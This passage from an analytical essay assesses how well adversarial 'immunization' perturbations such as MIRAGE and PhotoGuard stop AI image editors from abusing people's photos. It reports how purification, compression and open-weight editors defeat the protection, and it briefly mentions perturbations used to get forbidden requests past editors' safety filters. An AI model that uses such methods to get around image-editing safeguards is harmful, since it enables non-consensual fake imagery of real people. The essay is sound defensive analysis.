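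The protection did much worse against deliberate attempts to remove it. After a general-purpose clean-up with an open model, refusals fell to 56 percent on GPT Image, 65 percent on Gemini and 78 percent on Grok. An attack designed to reverse this kind of perturbation was far more effective, despite using less computation than the protection. The paper's text gives the resulting refusal rate as 12.5 percent on Gemini and Grok, while its table gives 10.5 and 6.2 percent.

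After the same attack, GPT Image refused only 8 percent of requests, but the AI judge still counted 48 percent of the photographs as protected because the person in the edited picture no longer looked the same. This partial protection is useful to someone worried about being recognisable in a fake.

An attacker can also avoid the commercial services by using an open-weight editor, which runs without a filter for MIRAGE to trigger. Nasery and colleagues tried adding a PhotoGuard-style objective aimed at one open FLUX model. In their examples, the commercial services refused to edit the resulting pictures, and the FLUX model edited them badly. They describe these results as preliminary. The photograph's owner would also have to know which open model the attacker will use.

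They justify their focus on commercial services partly by saying that methods such as PhotoGuard "already work well against open-source image-editors". Zhao and colleagues tested six protective methods on 2,100 inpainting tasks and found that this is true only under favourable conditions. All the perturbations targeted Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is also the editor used in the table. The figures, converted from the paper's PSNR values, show the typical difference between an edit of the treated picture and an edit of the clean original, in brightness levels out of 255. A larger difference means that more of the protection remains.

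| Protection | Left as it was | After JPEG compression | After purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 47 | 39 | 34 |
| DiffusionGuard | 44 | 31 | 28 |
| AdvPaint | 52 | 36 | 27 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 27 |

The bottom row shows that purifying an unprotected picture also changes the edit, by 27 levels. Compared with that baseline, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint had almost no effect left after purification, and PhotoGuard had only a little. Compression alone removed a good part of the protection, and websites routinely compress what people upload.

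Most of that test used masks, but a smaller test used plain instructions. For it, Zhao and colleagues recomputed the perturbations of PhotoGuard and two other methods directly against the open-weight editor Step1X-Edit. These disrupted its edits, as Nasery and colleagues would expect, but purification removed much of the effect. The older methods thus work on an open editor if the photograph's owner has guessed the right model, or a closely related one, and nobody has purified the picture. In the five-editor comparison, perturbations made for Stable Diffusion did not work on the two open models, Step1X-Edit and Qwen-Image.

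Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, tested a broader range of protections, including watermarks and cloaks for artists. Across eight case studies, widely available image models could strip protective signals without being adapted to the scheme, and often did so better than specialised attacks. None of the schemes was designed to stop instruction-driven editing. The closest was UnGANable, which protects faces from an older kind of deepfake model.

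The researchers tested removal on computer-generated faces and kept only the pictures that UnGANable had protected successfully, so before removal none of the reconstructed faces matched the face in the original picture. Afterward, 77.8 percent did. The researchers then tried to strengthen the protection by including one of their removal models in the calculation of the perturbation, but only about three of 17 pictures stayed protected.

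*Copying As Defense* (October 2026) argues that making an editor ignore the photograph is often the wrong aim, because the editor may then follow the instruction more freely. Its perturbation instead makes the editor rely on the photograph so heavily that it copies the picture rather than changing it. This protected photographs better than earlier methods did on two modern editors, FLUX Kontext and FIBO Edit. But the photograph's owner still needs the editor's weights, and the paper doesn't test whether the protection survives compression, resizing or purification.

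*PREEMPT* (2026) examines what happens to a photograph's protection over a series of edits not meant to remove it. The first edit that changes the picture's content causes most of the loss. If a friend gives a protected portrait a new background and reposts it, that copy may have little protection left.

### The owner has to commit first

These results have a common cause, which is that the owner has to act before the attacker. The owner chooses a perturbation, posts the photograph and can't alter the copies that other people save. The attacker can work on those copies later, possibly after years, with whatever tools exist by then. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, made this argument about tools that alter portraits to confuse face-recognition models, such as Fawkes, which had over 500,000 downloads. A company that collects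 the altered portraits can wait for better models instead of defeating the protection itself.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore reject the comparison with an arms race, in which each side can respond to the other. A better perturbation invented next year can protect new photographs but not those already collected. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* describes the same problem for image editing as a "first-mover disadvantage", and adds that the attacker has unlimited attempts. Suppose a perturbation works against 90 percent of editing tools, and its results on different tools are independent. Someone who tries seven tools will more likely than not find one that can edit the photograph, because the chance that the perturbation stops all seven is 0.9⁷, or about 0.48.

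Immunizing new photographs does not protect those already posted. A woman with 300 pictures online, some on friends' accounts and some on her employer's website, gains little from protecting the next one, because an attacker needs only one usable file. Stacking several perturbations on a picture may also make the protection easier to detect. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) found this effect when artists' cloaks were applied one after another.

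The argument is strongest when the harm can come at any time, as with a fake nude, or when the attacker loses nothing by waiting, as with a face-recognition company. It is weaker when the harm has a deadline or the attacker is impatient. A faked picture of a candidate matters most before the election, so a perturbation that works for three months could last through the campaign. A pupil who is angry with a classmate this week is unlikely to save her photograph until better software comes out.

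### Whether a higher cost is enough

Nasery and colleagues hope that making attacks harder will put some attackers off. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* likewise argues that the field should stop promising absolute prevention and judge a method partly by how much harder it makes an attack. The number of images fell sharply when X put Grok's public replies behind a paywall, which is some reason to think that small obstacles work. But the paywall applied to every photograph on the site, while immunization hinders only the editing of photographs that somebody has protected.

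A pupil might take a classmate's picture from her profile and open it in a mainstream editor on his phone. If she has added MIRAGE's perturbation to the picture and it still works, the editor refuses whatever he types. This helps least against requests for nudes, which the main services usually refuse anyway. It helps more against requests to show her being arrested or drunk at a party, because the service has no other way to know that she objects.

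The pupil can get around this without technical skill, however. He can use the school's class photograph or take a new picture of her himself. If he wants a nude, he can go to an undressing service, which has no obvious reason to filter out sexual images. An older perturbation might disrupt such a service, but only if it happened to work on the service's model. The protection therefore deters him mainly when he has only one photograph, uses a mainstream editor and gives up after a refusal. Some casual abusers surely fit that description, but the published tests count refusals and don't track what people do next.

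A former partner determined to humiliate her is much harder to deter. He may have dozens of unprotected pictures of her. If he has only protected ones, he can rent a computer and run an open-weight editor, which cost Yang and colleagues about 1.4 cents per edit, or remove the protection first. Learning to do this might take him an evening, but after that each further picture takes almost no effort or money, while she has to protect every new photograph she posts.

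### What protection costs the person protected

MIRAGE takes about 15 minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, so protecting 300 pictures would take 75 hours. Its changes to the pictures are also visible. Nasery and colleagues call them imperceptible in their summary, but note that higher budgets leave visible artefacts. Halving the budget to 8/255 would make the pictures look better, but Gemini would then edit a quarter of them. Zhao and colleagues found significant distortion in pictures protected with the six older methods at 16/255, and suggest that this strength is about the most people would accept.

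The protection also affects the subject herself, since ChatGPT will refuse if she asks it to brighten the picture. She can keep an unprotected copy for editing, but a grandmother who saved the picture from a family chat has only the protected one. The refusal also misleads honest users by suggesting that there is something indecent about the photograph.

That false signal could also trigger the automated filters on social networks, because MIRAGE makes an innocent picture resemble sexual material to a range of image models. Nasery and colleagues tested editing services, so it is uncertain how a social network would treat such a picture, but the network might hide the post or penalise the account. The risk is most worrying with a photograph of a child, which might set off a system that looks for child abuse material. Until someone has tested this, parents would be wise not to use sexual targets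 on pictures of their children.

Providers also have reasons to adjust their filters. Nasery and colleagues think the incentives favour the photograph's owner, because companies will tolerate false alarms when a harmful picture can damage them far more than a mistaken refusal. That is plausible while few people use the method, but customers would complain if millions of holiday pictures triggered refusals. Nasery and colleagues also mention concurrent work that uses similar perturbations to get forbidden requests past a filter. A provider that trained its filter to ignore such perturbations could easily disable MIRAGE too, without intending to.

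Immunization requires the people at risk of abuse to hear about it, find the computing power and keep up with new versions. Even then, many could not protect the relevant picture because it is on a website they don't control, such as the hospital's for the nurse in the earlier example or the school's for a child. It would be fairer for the hospital or school to protect pictures in bulk before publishing them. People may also start asking a victim why she had not protected her photographs, much as the police advised Al-Khatahtbeh to make her account private.

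### A signal that providers agree to honour

Much of this difficulty comes from trying to stop an editor against its provider's will. Providers could instead agree to check every upload for a mark that means "do not edit this person". The mark could be an invisible watermark, backed up by signed metadata. Because it would not have to disrupt the editor, it could be fainter than a protective perturbation. The service could also give the true reason for refusing an edit, and let the subject make her own edits once she had proved her identity.

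Cooperation would also ease the problem that owners must protect a picture before they know which models will be used to edit it. They can't update a perturbation once the picture is online, but a provider can make sure that each new model still respects old marks. This is close to the PhotoGuard proposal that companies keep old perturbations working on new models. X's setting that blocks Grok from editing a post is a narrower version, and it doesn't protect a copy that someone saves and opens in another company's editor.

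A watermark has to survive ordinary handling, and ideally it should also survive an edit made with someone else's tool. *Are Watermarked Images Editable?* (2026) presents SafeMark, a method that a willing provider can use to adapt its editor so that an owner's watermark remains detectable after an edit. The edited picture stays close to what the editor would otherwise have produced. Improving the detector afterwards did not recover watermarks that an ordinary editor had destroyed. SafeMark doesn't refuse edits, so a provider that wanted to refuse them for protected photographs would still have to check each upload.

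The table compares the three approaches by the route an abuser might take. The entries for the agreed mark are expectations, since nobody has tested such a scheme at scale.

| Route | Older perturbation | MIRAGE | Agreed mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream commercial editor | Little effect | Refusal in most tests | Refusal, if the company takes part |
| Open-weight editor | Works if the model matches and nobody has cleaned the picture | No effect | No effect |
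| Undressing service | Depends on its model | Probably no effect | Probably ignored |
| Old copy without protection | No effect | No effect | No effect |

An agreed mark therefore has the same large gaps as MIRAGE. A determined attacker could remove it, and it would do nothing against a service that wants business from abusers. But it would probably be more dependable than MIRAGE on mainstream services, with fewer side effects.

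As with PhotoGuard's plan, companies would need a reason to do this for people who may not be their customers. Signatories to the EU's code of practice already agree to keep metadata marks on uploaded pictures where feasible. A duty to act on a "do not edit" mark would go further, and somebody would have to decide who may apply one. If any uploader could, a politician's staff could mark every official portrait to prevent satire. If only the person shown could, the system would have to check identities, which brings back the privacy problem of face registers.
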